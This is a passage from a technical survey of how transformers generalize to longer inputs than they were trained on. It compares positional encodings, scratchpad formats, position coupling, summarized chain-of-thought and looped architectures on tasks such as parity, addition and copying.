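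The other two errors were on bracket strings with nesting limited to depth 4. Adding the depth limit to the Dyck-1 program takes one more comparison, and Altabaa and colleagues also constructed a program for two kinds of bracket. But no run on either task generalized to 256 pairs. Every other theory that applies to these tasks also incorrectly predicted generalization.

Several things could explain the failure. Training on up to 32 pairs may not be enough to rule out every wrong algorithm, and the scoring allowed very few errors in long bracket strings. Training may also have found a more complicated solution that fits the short strings. C-RASP alone can't distinguish these explanations, since it only determines whether a program exists.

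### Globality and what training can find

In *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) propose a different measure, globality, which concerns learning directly. A task's globality is the smallest number of input tokens that, together with the overall count of each symbol, give noticeable information about the answer. According to Altabaa and colleagues' summary, Abbe and colleagues conjecture that transformers can learn to do at least slightly better than chance if and only if this number stays constant as inputs grow.

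If the answer is the parity of three fixed bits in a long random string, the globality is 3 at any length, because the three bits together determine the answer but any two give essentially no information about it. If the answer is the parity of half the bits, the globality grows with the string, and the conjecture predicts that training will fail on long inputs. The models of Altabaa and colleagues could learn the parity of two fixed bits, which is consistent with the conjecture.

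Globality doesn't explain why transformers fail on ordinary parity. Its definition includes the count of each symbol, and the number of ones determines the parity, so ordinary parity has a globality of zero. Average sensitivity does predict that ordinary parity is hard to learn.

Low globality is also a weak predictor of how accurate a model will become. Altabaa and colleagues' models couldn't learn the parity of two or three positions named in the input, although only a handful of tokens matter for any given input. This doesn't contradict the conjecture, which only concerns doing slightly better than chance and doesn't specify how much training is needed.

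Even when globality correctly predicts that a model can learn a task, the model may not generalize to longer inputs. Abbe and colleagues treat generalization beyond the training data as a further problem and propose an "inductive scratchpad", a format for writing intermediate steps, to address it.

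## Changing how positions are encoded

A transformer can fail to learn a rule from short examples even when the rule works at every length. Changing the positional encoding can help because it changes which rules are easy to express. For example, "look seven tokens back" is the same operation everywhere in the input if the encoding represents distances between tokens. If it represents absolute positions, the model has to learn that position 14 should look at position 7, position 15 at position 8, and so on.

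### Absolute positions

An absolute encoding adds a position vector $p_j$ to the vector of the token at position $j$. In the learned version, training adjusts each $p_j$ separately, so positions beyond the training length have either no vector or an untrained one. The sinusoidal version calculates the vector instead:

$$p_j = (\sin \omega_1 j,\ \cos \omega_1 j,\ \ldots,\ \sin \omega_{d/2}\, j,\ \cos \omega_{d/2}\, j), \qquad \omega_i = 10000^{-2i/d}$$

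Here $d$ is the number of entries in the vector. Each sine and cosine pair turns like a clock hand, the fastest about once every 6 tokens and the slowest about once every 63,000.

The sinusoidal formula gives a vector for any position, but some components of that vector change very slowly. If a model is trained on inputs of 40 tokens, a component that repeats every 1,000 tokens goes through only 4% of its cycle during training. At position 400 it is 40% of the way through, and the later layers have not been trained on the values it produces there.

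### Distances between tokens

Relative encodings make the attention score depend on the distance between two tokens. The pretrained T5 models do this by adding a learned number, or bias, to the score between a query at position $t$ and a key at position $i$:

$$q_t \cdot k_i + b(t-i)$$

Each attention head has a table of 32 such numbers. Distances from 0 to 15 have one each, and longer distances share the rest in groups that get wider. All distances of 113 tokens or more share the last number, so once the training examples are long enough to include such distances, a longer input uses no untrained numbers. However, sharing makes the bias less precise. To copy a 101-bit string in the format of Wen and colleagues, a model needs the bit 103 tokens back, but the bias alone cannot pick out that bit because all distances from 99 to 112 have the same bias.

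Press, Smith and Lewis (2021), in *Train Short, Test Long*, replaced the table with a fixed penalty that grows with distance. Their encoding is called ALiBi:

$$q_t \cdot k_i - m\,(t-i)$$

In a model with eight heads, the slopes $m$ are $\frac12, \frac14, \ldots, \frac1{256}$. The slopes are fixed, not learned, and the rule applies at any distance. But a faraway token needs a much higher content score to receive as much attention as a nearby one. Even in the head with the gentlest slope, the penalty at 2,000 tokens is 7.8.

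RoPE, the usual choice in large language models, rotates queries and keys. It splits each vector into pairs of entries, treats a pair as an arrow in a plane, and turns the arrow at position $t$ by an angle $t\theta$. For one pair, the score becomes

$$|q_t|\,|k_i| \cos\bigl(\varphi - (t-i)\,\theta\bigr)$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle from the query to the key before the rotation. The score is highest when $(t-i)\theta = \varphi$. Each pair has its own $\theta$, and a head can learn to look seven tokens back by setting $\varphi = 7\theta$ in all of them. It has no equally simple way to look back by a distance that depends on the length of the input.

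Like the sinusoids, the slower pairs reach new angles on longer inputs. A pair with $\theta = 0.01$ turns by 1 radian over 100 tokens and by 10 radians over 1,000.

### No encoding at all

A causal transformer without an encoding (NoPE) can work out positions for itself, as Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, proved in two steps. In the first layer, a head gives all $t$ tokens so far equal weight, with a value of 1 for the start token and 0 for every other token. Its output is $1/t$, which the feed-forward network can convert to $t$. In a later layer, the query can then contain the numbers $(1, -t)$ and the key the numbers $(i, 1)$, which contribute

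$$1 \cdot i + (-t) \cdot 1 = -(t-i)$$

to the score. This is ALiBi's penalty with a slope of 1.

The proof shows only that suitable weights exist. The signal $1/t$ also gets harder to use as the input grows, because it changes by 0.009 between positions 10 and 11 but by only 0.000001 between positions 1,000 and 1,001. A network trained on short inputs has not been trained to distinguish such close values.

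To find out what NoPE models learn in practice, Kazemnejad and colleagues compared their attention patterns with those of models that use other encodings. NoPE's patterns were most similar to those of models with T5's bias and least similar to those of models with sinusoids or RoPE. This suggests that NoPE models learn something like a relative encoding, although the comparison used only the most similar pair of heads in each layer.

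### Randomized positions

*Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2023) keeps the existing encodings but changes the position numbers. For an input of $n$ tokens, the method draws $n$ different numbers from a range much longer than any test input and sorts them. Five tokens might get the positions 113, 407, 962, 1,310 and 1,877. Short training inputs then include the large position numbers that would otherwise appear only in long inputs.

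Randomized positional encodings raised accuracy on unseen lengths by an average of 12.0% across 15 algorithmic tasks. The method preserves the order of the tokens but not their exact distances, because the token seven places back may not have a position number exactly seven lower. The designer also has to choose the maximum length in advance.

### Why predicting long text is a weak test

Press and colleagues judged ALiBi by perplexity, the exponential of a model's average loss when predicting the next token (lower is better). They trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model with ALiBi on sequences of 1,024 tokens. When they tested it on sequences of 2,048 tokens, its perplexity matched that of a model with sinusoidal position encodings trained on sequences of 2,048.

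This doesn't show that the model can apply an algorithm to longer inputs. The next word in ordinary text depends mostly on nearby words, and ALiBi concentrates attention on those. If all tokens have the same content score and the input is long, a head with slope $m$ puts a fraction

$$e^{-mw}$$

of its weight on tokens at least $w$ places back. For the gentlest slope, $\frac1{256}$, only 1.8% of the weight goes to tokens 1,024 or more places back. Doubling the input from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens therefore hardly changes what the heads collect. For parity or copying, where a distant bit matters as much as a nearby one, this would be a serious defect.

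Kazemnejad and colleagues make the same objection. They cite *Dissecting Transformer Length Extrapolation via the Lens of Receptive Field Analysis* (Chi, Fan and colleagues, 2023), which reproduced ALiBi's results by simply blocking attention to all tokens beyond a fixed distance.

Their own test on program code fits this explanation. They trained three models with 1.3 billion parameters on 1,024 tokens at a time, then measured perplexity on the final tokens of each file while varying how much preceding code each model received. The table gives the results for files of 2,750 to 3,000 tokens.

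| Tokens of context | 1,024 | 1,200 | 1,400 | 1,600 | 1,800 | 2,560 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoPE | 2.67 | 2.62 | 2.50 | 3.84 | 41.2 | 536 |
| ALiBi | 2.74 | 2.74 | 2.74 | 3.68 | 13.8 | 150 |
| RoPE | 2.61 | 3.32 | 156 | 507 | 675 | 760 |

RoPE broke down soon after the training length. NoPE's predictions improved with extra context up to 1,400 tokens, but ALiBi's stayed the same, as one would expect if it made little use of distant code. Kazemnejad and colleagues say that both generalized up to 1,800 tokens, but 1,400 tokens, or 1.4 times the training length, is a safer figure for these files because both perplexities had risen several times over by 1,800.

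### Two comparisons on algorithmic tasks

Kazemnejad and colleagues also compared five encodings on ten tasks, including copying, addition, sorting, parity and SCAN. They trained models of about 107 million parameters from scratch, with three random seeds for each combination of task and encoding. For the tasks they generated themselves, each training set had 100,000 examples of length up to 20, and test examples had lengths up to 40. They scored answers by exact match and ranked the encodings on each task.

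Almost all the models were close to perfect at the training lengths. On longer inputs, the average ranking was as follows:

1. NoPE
2. T5's relative bias, which was close behind
3. ALiBi
4. RoPE, which was only marginally better than sinusoids
5. Sinusoids

This result was surprising in 2023 because the simplest option did best and the encoding that new language models were adopting did badly. NoPE is also faster than T5's bias, which can almost double the time needed to train a model and generate answers.

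However, an average rank doesn't show how accurate the top-ranked encoding was, because an encoding can rank first on a task that every model fails. The test also stopped at twice the training length. When Kazemnejad and colleagues fine-tuned their larger code models on the same tasks in a preliminary experiment, the encodings performed identically. They attribute this to the examples being much shorter than the 1,024 tokens the models had already trained on.

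The 2026 experiments of Altabaa and colleagues do not support a single ranking. They tested nine options: NoPE with and without a start token, sinusoids, RoPE, a version of RoPE that rescales its angles for long inputs, ALiBi, and three learned relative encodings. They also required success at eight times the training length, where Kazemnejad and colleagues had tested up to twice. Different encodings succeeded on different tasks:

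| Task | Encodings that worked up to size 256 | What a general solution needs |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol at a named position among the first 20 | sinusoidal | a place counted from the start |
| One-hop retrieval | relative | the most recent match |
| Dyck-1, any depth | only NoPE, with a start token | counts of brackets |

The last column suggests why each encoding suited its task, but this explanation is post hoc. The evidence for NoPE on brackets is also weak, since only one run succeeded.

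A clearer example is the task of finding an edge in a graph. The one design that generalized after receiving feedback on every edge used a relative encoding that treats all distances above 16 alike. In that version of the task, the question comes before the list of edges, so once the model is more than 16 tokens past the question, the encoded distance to it stays the same however long the list gets. This may be why the design generalized.

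The choice of encoding should therefore depend on the task. NoPE is a reasonable first candidate for a task that only needs counts, but its top place in the 2023 ranking is weak evidence that it will work on a new task.

### Giving matching digits the same position

Addition follows the same rule in every column, so moving both numbers one column left moves their sum one column left. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Understanding of Generalization for Generative Transformer Models in Arithmetic Reasoning Tasks*, argue that this is why relative encodings suit addition.

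The same argument explains why results differ between some similar tasks. The remainder of a sum after division by 100 depends only on the last two digits of each number, so the model can ignore the extra digits in longer numbers, but the remainder after division by 101 depends on every digit. Xu and colleagues attribute erratic results on such tasks to this mismatch between the divisor and base 10.

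A model with a relative encoding still has to identify which digits belong together. Suppose it adds two $n$-digit numbers and writes the answer starting from the ones digit. When it is about to write column $k$, the matching digit of the first number is $n + 2k$ tokens back, and the matching digit of the second is $2k - 1$ tokens back. For 100-digit numbers, the first distance ranges from 102 to 300, so no fixed offset works for every column.

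Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024), in *Position Coupling*, solved this by giving digits in the same column the same position number. Take 653 + 49 = 702. The method pads the numbers to the same width and reverses the answer, which gives 653 + 049 = 2070. If the ones column is number 1, the digits have these positions:

| | First number | Second number | Answer, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 6, 5, 3 | 0, 4, 9 | 2, 0, 7, 0 |
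| Ordinary positions | 1, 2, 3 | 5, 6, 7 | 9, 10, 11, 12 |
| Coupled positions | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |

(The plus and equals signs take up ordinary positions 4 and 8.)

Suppose the model has just written the 2, which has coupled position 1. For the next digit, it needs the two digits at position 2, which are 5 and 4, and any carry from position 1. The digits at position 1 are 3 and 9, which sum to 12, so the carry is 1. Since 5 + 4 + 1 = 10, the next digit is 0.

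The model can also work out the next carry from a single column. The digits 5 and 4 add to 9, but the answer digit in that column is 0, so a carry must have come in and another must go out. The hundreds digit is therefore 6 + 0 + 1 = 7. Each step uses only the current column and the one before it, however long the numbers are.

Longer numbers would still use position numbers that the model had not seen, so Cho and colleagues started the numbering at a random point during training. This gave every position up to a chosen maximum some training. Models trained on numbers of 1 to 30 digits could add numbers of up to 200 digits, 6.7 times the longest training length. Cho and colleagues also proved that one layer with coupled positions can add numbers whose length grows exponentially with the size of the model's vectors.

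McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024) developed a similar method in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*. Their Abacus embeddings give each digit a position within its number, counting from 1 (plus a random offset during training). Numbers are written in reverse, so 653 + 49 becomes 356 + 94, with positions 1, 2, 3 and 1, 2. Both ones digits get position 1 without any padding. After training on numbers of up to 20 digits, their best models, which also looped their layers, got up to 99% of 100-digit sums right.

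Both results clearly improve on that of Zhou and colleagues (2024), who reached 2.5 times the training length with index hints in the text. The ratios are not strictly comparable because the groups used different models and training data.

Adding many numbers is harder than adding two, because both the count of numbers and their length can grow. Cho, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count*, gave each token several position numbers and had the model write intermediate steps. Their models handled about two to three times as many numbers as in training, and numbers about two to three times as long. These ratios are smaller than for adding two numbers, but the total input grows with the product of count and length.

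### Copying on a grid

2D-RoPE, which Wen and colleagues introduced in July 2026, gives each token a row and a column. The first token is at row 0, column 0. Each later token is one column to the right of the token before it, or at column 0 of the next row if the token before it was a line break. The method rotates half of each query and key according to the token's row and the other half according to its column. The attention score between two tokens therefore depends on how many rows and columns separate them.

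In their copying task, two markers come before the source string, and a line break and two more markers come after it. For the string 0110, the grid looks like this:

| | Column 0 | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 | Column 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 0 | marker | marker | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | line break |
| Row 1 | marker | marker | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | |

Suppose the model has copied the first two bits, so its latest token is the 1 in column 3 of row 1. The next bit to copy is in column 4 of row 0, which is one row up and one column to the right. This offset is the same at every step and for every string length, whereas in ordinary positions the distance to the next bit changes with the length of the string.

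Wen and colleagues proved that no one-layer transformer with RoPE, ALiBi or NoPE can copy every binary string of up to five bits, but that one layer with 2D-RoPE can copy much longer strings.

2D-RoPE, which numbers positions by row and column, let one-layer models trained on 100-bit strings copy strings up to 1,000 times as long. Models with 12 layers copied strings up to 100 times as long, or 10,000 bits. Their limit may be lower because a deeper model can also learn other rules that fit the short training strings.

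The advantage was smaller in language models. Wen and colleagues pretrained models on web text and then fine-tuned them to copy strings of up to about 1,000 tokens. The table shows the percentage of exact copies for strings with unequal numbers of the two symbols.

| Model | 1K tokens | 2K | 4K | 8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE, 1.4 billion parameters | 99.6 | 26.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 2D-RoPE, 1.4 billion parameters | 100.0 | 100.0 | 92.0 | 61.8 |
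| RoPE, 730 million parameters | 97.0 | 11.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 2D-RoPE, 730 million parameters | 99.4 | 74.6 | 12.8 | 0.0 |

2D-RoPE did better than RoPE in every comparison except at 8K tokens with 730 million parameters, where both models scored zero. Even the larger 2D-RoPE model became unreliable at eight times the training length. The change did not noticeably harm other abilities. On a set of common-sense benchmarks, the larger models averaged 46.8% with 2D-RoPE and 45.9% with RoPE.

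### Has the designer already solved the task?

One objection to these methods is that the designer supplies the alignment that the model was supposed to learn. Matching up the digits is one of the main difficulties in adding long numbers, and position coupling does it before training starts. The results show that a transformer can learn the rule for a single column from short sums and apply it to longer ones, but not that it can discover which digits to add together.

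The objection is even stronger for copying. Once source and copy are aligned on a grid, the model only has to look up the token at a fixed offset. Success at 1,000 times the training length is therefore impressive as engineering, but it provides little evidence about whether transformers can find general algorithms on their own.

Someone who needs a model to add long numbers can reasonably build the alignment of digit columns into the position encoding, but the method then generalizes only to problems that fit that alignment. Position coupling requires the designer to know which tokens are digits, which number each belongs to and how the answer relates to them, so a different task needs a different scheme. 2D-RoPE assumes less because it applies one rule to all text and uses line breaks that are often already there.

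Even so, 2D-RoPE depends heavily on the line break. When Wen and colleagues replaced it with an asterisk, the whole input was placed in one row, and the model showed little or no length generalization. The examples still had a clear boundary between the source and the copy, but the encoding no longer used it.

Auto-2D-RoPE addresses this by learning the coordinates. Each layer uses a token's vector to calculate how the coordinates should change at that point, then combines these changes along the sequence. The model can therefore learn when to move to the next column and when to start a new row. With the asterisk as separator, it still copied strings longer than those in training.

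This partly answers the objection, since the model had to find the boundary from the data. But the designer still chose a grid with two coordinates, which suits copying particularly well. Combining the changes token by token also adds something like the running state of a recurrent network, so the improvement may not come from position encoding alone. Wen and colleagues leave open how well the method would work for training large language models.

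## Changing the data format and adding a scratchpad

A designer can change the format of the training examples instead of changing how the transformer encodes positions. Some formats only reorder or label the digits. Others add a scratchpad of intermediate steps that the model writes before its answer.

### Writing the answer from the lowest digit

When a transformer adds two numbers, it writes the answer from left to right, although carries move from right to left. For example, 457 + 542 = 999, but 457 + 543 = 1000. Changing only the last digit of the question changes the first digit of the answer from 9 to 1, so the model has to take every column into account in a single pass to write that first digit.

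Writing the answer backwards removes this problem. For 457 + 543, the model writes 0001:

| Column | Digits | Carry in | Digit written | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 7, 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Tens | 5, 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 4, 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Thousands | none | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each digit now depends on one column and one carry. The model does not write the carry down, but, as with position coupling, it can work it out from the column it has just finished. If the digits there were $a$ and $b$ and the answer digit was $s$, the carry out is

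$$c = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a + b > s \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the normal order, the carry into a column depends on the nearest column to its right whose digits don't add up to 9. A transformer can search for that column. Zhou and colleagues (2023) wrote a RASP-L program for addition in this order, but it is much longer than their program for reversed answers. Their models also learned reversed addition faster. They credit *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (Lee, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2023) with the observation that reversed answers are easier.

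### Labels that mark matching digits

Reversing the answer doesn't help the model find the right column. Index hints do this by putting the same label in front of all digits in the same column. With hints and a reversed answer, 54 + 37 = 91 becomes

a5b4 + a3b7 > b1a9

After writing the label b in the answer, the model can find the two earlier b's and read the digits that follow them, 4 and 7. It only has to match tokens, whereas without labels it would have to calculate positions. With the labels, Zhou and colleagues' models could add random 50-digit numbers in either order, while without them accuracy fell to chance level just beyond the training length.

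Index hints almost double the length of the text. They also set a maximum length for the numbers in advance, because each label is a token and the model can only use labels it has seen in training. Like position coupling, they provide the alignment of the digits, so the model doesn't have to discover it.

### What a scratchpad changes

Nye, Andreassen and colleagues introduced the scratchpad method in *Show Your Work* (2021). They trained models to write out the steps of an algorithm as text. For 57 + 68, a scratchpad could contain the following steps:

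| Step | Digits | Calculation | Answer digit | New carry | Still to add |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7, 8 | 7 + 8 + 0 = 15 | 5 | 1 | 5 + 6 |
| 2 | 5, 6 | 5 + 6 + 1 = 12 | 2 | 1 | nothing |

The model then puts the last carry in front and writes 125. Every token it writes takes another pass through its layers, so a longer scratchpad lets it do more sequential computation. The carry is now a token that later steps can read, and each calculation involves only one column.

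Some tasks need this stored value more than others. In reversed addition, the model can recover the carry from the question and the answer so far. In parity, nothing in the string records whether the number of ones so far is odd or even, so the model has to write it down. Zhou and colleagues designed a scratchpad for this. For the string 00110, the question and the scratchpad are

a0b0c1d1e0 > + c − d +

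In the scratchpad, a plus means even parity and a minus means odd. The scratchpad starts with a plus, then lists the label of each 1 followed by the parity up to and including that 1. The last sign is the answer. At each step, the model only has to find the next 1 and flip the sign. With this scratchpad, some models trained on up to 30 bits were perfect at 50 bits, as were all models trained on up to 40 bits.

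Globality, the number of tokens a model must combine to learn anything about the answer, gives a way to measure how much easier the steps are. Abbe and colleagues consider the parity of $k$ chosen bits $x_1, \ldots, x_k$ in a longer string, which has a globality of $k$ if $k$ is at most half the length of the string. A scratchpad can instead record the running parity $y_i$:

$$y_i = (y_{i-1} + x_i) \bmod 2$$

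Each step now needs only two tokens, $y_{i-1}$ and $x_i$, however large $k$ is.

The model also needs training on what to write in the scratchpad. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a scratchpad can't overcome high globality if the training data include only final answers. They prove a version of this for one graph task and an idealized form of training.

### Why a scratchpad often fails on longer inputs

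A scratchpad gets longer with the input, so the model still has to find the right place in a text longer than any in training. If each step of an addition repeats the digits still to be added, as in the table above, these copies take $n(n-1)$ tokens for two $n$-digit numbers, which is 56 tokens for 8-digit numbers and 240 for 16-digit ones.

Kazemnejad and colleagues tested whether scratchpads make the choice of positional encoding unimportant. They trained models with five encodings on mathematical and reasoning tasks, including addition, sorting and parity. They varied the scratchpad format by including or leaving out five parts of each step: the input, the calculation, the result, the updated variables and the remaining input. To avoid running out of memory, they trained these models on lengths up to 8 instead of 20.

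Scratchpads helped only with addition, whatever the encoding or format. On addition, performance still depended on the encoding, and NoPE and T5's relative bias did best. Models with these two encodings attended both to nearby tokens, such as those in the current step, and to distant ones, such as those in the question. ALiBi models attended mostly to nearby tokens, while models with RoPE or sinusoids spread their attention more evenly. A scratchpad may work best when the model attends to both nearby and distant tokens, but the attention measurements are averages over all heads and don't show that the attention pattern caused the better results.

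The scratchpad of Zhou and colleagues worked on parity, but those of Kazemnejad and colleagues did not help. Anil and colleagues had also trained models to write the running parity, and on longer strings these models made mistakes from the first few steps. Index hints are a likely reason for the difference, because they let a model find its place by matching a label. But Zhou and colleagues also trained on much longer strings than Kazemnejad and colleagues, which may explain part of the difference.

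A scratchpad can even make a model worse. Zhou and colleagues trained models to find the most frequent symbol in a string, a task transformers do well without intermediate steps. Even models trained on strings of at most 10 symbols reached a median accuracy of 50% on strings of 60 symbols, with 52 possible answers. Adding a scratchpad lowered the accuracy of the final answer on longer strings and slowed down training. This scratchpad included sorting, but a version without sorting had a similar effect.

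Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the length of the RASP-L programs. A short program can find the most frequent symbol directly, but writing the scratchpad requires a more complex one. Scratchpad steps that seem natural to a person can therefore be harder for a transformer than the original question.

### Copying each step with a small change

Hou and colleagues proposed scratchpads called Turing Programs, which use copying as the basic operation. They are named after the Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any algorithm by changing one symbol at a time on a long tape. Most of the tape stays the same from one step to the next, so a scratchpad can represent each step as a slightly changed copy of the last.

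In their addition format, letters mark the column that the model is adding, with a for 0, b for 1 and so on up to j for 9. The brackets contain the carry and the answer so far. For 4324 + 139, the model writes these lines:

| Line | What happens |
|---|---|
| 4324+139 | the question |
| 432e+13j (1,3) | 4 + 9 = 13: write 3, carry 1 |
| 43c+1d (0,63) | 2 + 3 + 1 = 6 |
| 4d+b (0,463) | 3 + 1 = 4 |
| e+^ (0,4463) | 4 and nothing left to add |
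| 4463 | the answer |

Each line of the scratchpad contains everything the model needs to write the next one, so it doesn't matter that, in a 100-digit sum, the question soon falls outside the 500 tokens the model can attend to.

Copying lines longer than those in training requires a suitable positional encoding. Hou and colleagues used Hard-ALiBi, which Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues had introduced in *Repeat After Me* (2024). Some attention heads can see only the last $m$ tokens, because the encoding adds the following bias to their attention scores:

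$$b(t,i) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } t - i < m \\ -\infty & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The other heads have no positional encoding and no limit on distance. In the addition model, 6 of the 16 heads in each layer had windows of 1 to 6 tokens. The local heads can identify the last few tokens the model wrote, and the others can find the same tokens earlier in the text.

With Turing Programs, the model trained on numbers of up to 50 digits and got 98% of 100-digit sums exactly right. Each sum takes about 100 lines, so if errors are independent, the model must get about 99.98% of lines right. The addition recipe of Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024) had reached 2.5 times its training length, but its format was specific to addition. Turing Programs also worked for multiplying a long number by a 1-digit or 3-digit number, with 97% accuracy at 100 digits after training on up to 50.

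Hou and colleagues also trained models on ten randomly generated Turing machines. The models predicted the next step almost perfectly on tapes two to three times as long as those in training. This supports the claim that the method can work for many algorithms, but the test covered only single steps, and errors can accumulate over a whole program.

To support the method, Hou and colleagues proved that a short RASP program can simulate a Turing machine for many steps. Their program copies by matching the last $n$ tokens, so the proof assumes that no sequence of $n$ tokens occurs twice in the input. If the trained models copy in the same way, they could fail on repetitive numbers, as other models do when they copy repetitive strings. The addition test may not have exposed this failure because it used random digits, which rarely repeat a long sequence.

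Turing Programs also require long scratchpads. In the format above, adding two 100-digit numbers takes more than 15,000 tokens. Hou and colleagues accept that this length may not be practical, and they present their results mainly as evidence that length generalization is possible.

### Hiding the earlier steps

A model can learn to write a scratchpad of the usual length without learning a step it can repeat any number of times. Abbe and colleagues used a graph task to separate the number of steps from the length of the input. The input lists the connections in a graph made of one or two closed loops, and the model must say whether two nodes are on the same loop. The model's scratchpad follows the loop from the first node, one connection at a time, until it reaches the second node or returns to the start.

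Every graph had 24 nodes and 24 connections, but the training examples needed 6 steps and the test examples needed 12. The model quickly learned to solve the training examples perfectly but failed on the test examples. Each step was easy to learn because it had low globality, but what the model learned still depended on the number of steps.

Their solution is the inductive scratchpad, in which each state depends only on the question $Q$ and the state before it:

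$$s_{i+1} = g(Q, s_i)$$

Special tokens separate the states. While the model writes a new state, an attention mask hides all earlier states except the most recent one, and the method renumbers the positions as if that recent state came directly after the question. Every step then has the same form as the first few, and the model learns a single function $g$. With this change, the model generalized from 6 steps to 12 on the graph task.

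Abbe and colleagues also applied the method to parity and addition:

| Task and format | Longest in training | Longest with good generalization |
|---|---|---|
| Parity, random spaces between bits | 30 bits | 50 to 55 bits, depending on the seed |
| Addition, random spaces between digits | 10 digits | 18 digits |
| Addition, shifting the numbers at each step | 4 digits | 26 digits |

The shifting format reaches 6.5 times the training length, but it needs random extra tokens in the question and is less natural to write.

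In these tasks, hiding old steps solves only part of the problem, because the question also gets longer. The model must still find the 45th bit of a string after training on 30-bit strings. The random spaces probably help the way randomized position numbers do, by moving the bits of short strings to positions that would otherwise occur only in long ones.

### Steps that depend on a few short pieces of text

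Xiao and Liu (2025), in *Generalizing Reasoning Problems to Longer Lengths*, propose a condition for checking whether a scratchpad format gives the model enough information to find its place. They consider scratchpads in which the model turns one line into the next. Take these two unfinished sums, where c stands for a carry of 1 in the column the model is about to fill:

| Unfinished sum | Next column | Digit that replaces c |
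|---|---|---|
| 123 + 567 = c0 | 2 + 6 + 1 = 9 | 9 |
| 12342 + 45678 = c0 | 4 + 7 + 1 = 12 | 2 |

Both lines contain the pieces 123, 567 and c0. A model that learned from the shorter sum to write 9 whenever it found these pieces would get the longer one wrong. Xiao and Liu avoid the conflict by tagging the two digits to add and the place for the result. The tags are on 2, 6 and c in the shorter sum and on 4, 7 and c in the longer one, so the tagged pieces are no longer the same.

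Their condition is called $(n,r)$-consistency. Let $S$ be a line and $f(S)$ the correct next line. A context $h$ is a list of at most $n$ pieces, each $r$ tokens long, and $p(h,S)$ is the position in $S$ of the middle of the first piece. The context is consistent if

$$f(S)[p(h,S)] = f(S')[p(h,S')]$$

for any two lines $S$ and $S'$ that contain all its pieces. A format is $(n,r)$-consistent if every position in every line has a consistent context. For addition with tags, three pieces of three tokens are enough, so it is $(3,3)$-consistent.

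The distances between the pieces and the length of the line don't matter. A finite vocabulary allows only finitely many contexts of this size, so short examples could in principle include all of them.

Xiao and Liu proved that for every $(n,r)$-consistent format, some transformer with $n$ layers writes the correct next line at any length. The proof doesn't guarantee that training will find this transformer, but models trained with consistent formats did generalize in their experiments. Models trained on at most 7 bits were perfect on parity tests of up to 99 bits, those trained on 7-digit addition were perfect on up to 20 digits, and those trained on 5-digit multiplication were perfect on up to 10 digits. Models trained on addition and multiplication in formats that were not consistent generalized poorly.

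The better results with tags could come partly from the architecture rather than the tags. For addition with tags, Xiao and Liu used six layers, half of which could attend only to nearby tokens, while for addition without tags they used three layers without this restriction. Someone also has to design the tags by hand for each task. Xiao and Liu describe an automatic method, but it requires too much computation to be practical.

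### Replacing old steps with a summary

A model can also discard old steps by writing a summary and continuing from the summary alone. Others had proposed various forms of this approach, and Brösamle and Eckstein (2026) proved in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* that transformers can use it to simulate a Turing machine. If the machine takes $t$ steps and uses $s$ cells of tape, the total text still grows in proportion to $t$, but the text the model needs at any one time grows only with $s$. Many algorithms take far more steps than they use cells of memory, so summarizing can greatly reduce the text the model needs at once.

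The experiments used small transformers trained to solve Sudoku puzzles by depth-first search, which means filling in cells and backtracking when a choice leads to a contradiction. In the version with summaries, the model wrote 512 tokens of search at a time and then summarized the state of the search.

Models that kept the whole search in context failed on puzzles that needed much more text than those in training. With training puzzles of up to 16,384 tokens, a six-layer model did badly even on puzzles well below that limit. Increasing the six-layer model's numerical precision made almost no difference, but an eight-layer model did well on these puzzles. A summarizing model learned the algorithm well with only six layers.

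A larger summarizing model with 12 layers was trained on puzzles that needed at most 4,096 tokens of ordinary scratchpad. It solved 99.96% of 10,000 random test puzzles and 92 of the 100 hardest ones, which needed between 1 and 9 million tokens each. If its errors were independent, it made at most about one fatal error in 12 million tokens.

This is generalization to many more steps, not to larger inputs. Every puzzle has 81 cells, so the summary doesn't need to grow with the length of the search, and the model can reuse the same short context thousands of times. But when the task is adding numbers, a summary would have to include all the digits still to be added. It would be longer for longer numbers, and the model would still have to find the right digits in it.

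## Changing the architecture and the training

A looped transformer applies the same block of layers repeatedly before it answers, which gives it more computation without the extra tokens that a scratchpad requires. A longer input can go through the block more times, so the depth is not fixed. Other methods keep the architecture and change the training, for example by adding longer examples or by changing the regularization.

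### One block, applied many times

RASP-L has no loops, and there is no known RASP-L program for parity, addition or copying strings with repeated symbols. In *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization*, Fan, Du and colleagues (2024) allowed a RASP-L program to run $T(n)$ times, where $n$ is the length of the problem, and found such programs for all three tasks.

For parity, each loop moves the string one place to the right and combines the bit that arrives at the answer position with the answer so far. On 01101, this gives:

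| Loop | Bit that arrives | Answer so far | Bits left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0110 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 011 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 01 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | none |

The final 1 means that the number of ones is odd. For binary addition, each loop adds two rows of bits column by column without carrying, and puts the carries in a second row for the next loop to add. The addition takes at most $n + 1$ loops.

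A looped transformer has to learn such a step as the function $F$ computed by its block. If $E$ contains the vectors of the input tokens and $H_{t-1}$ is the output of the previous loop, the next output is

$$H_t = F(H_{t-1} + E)$$

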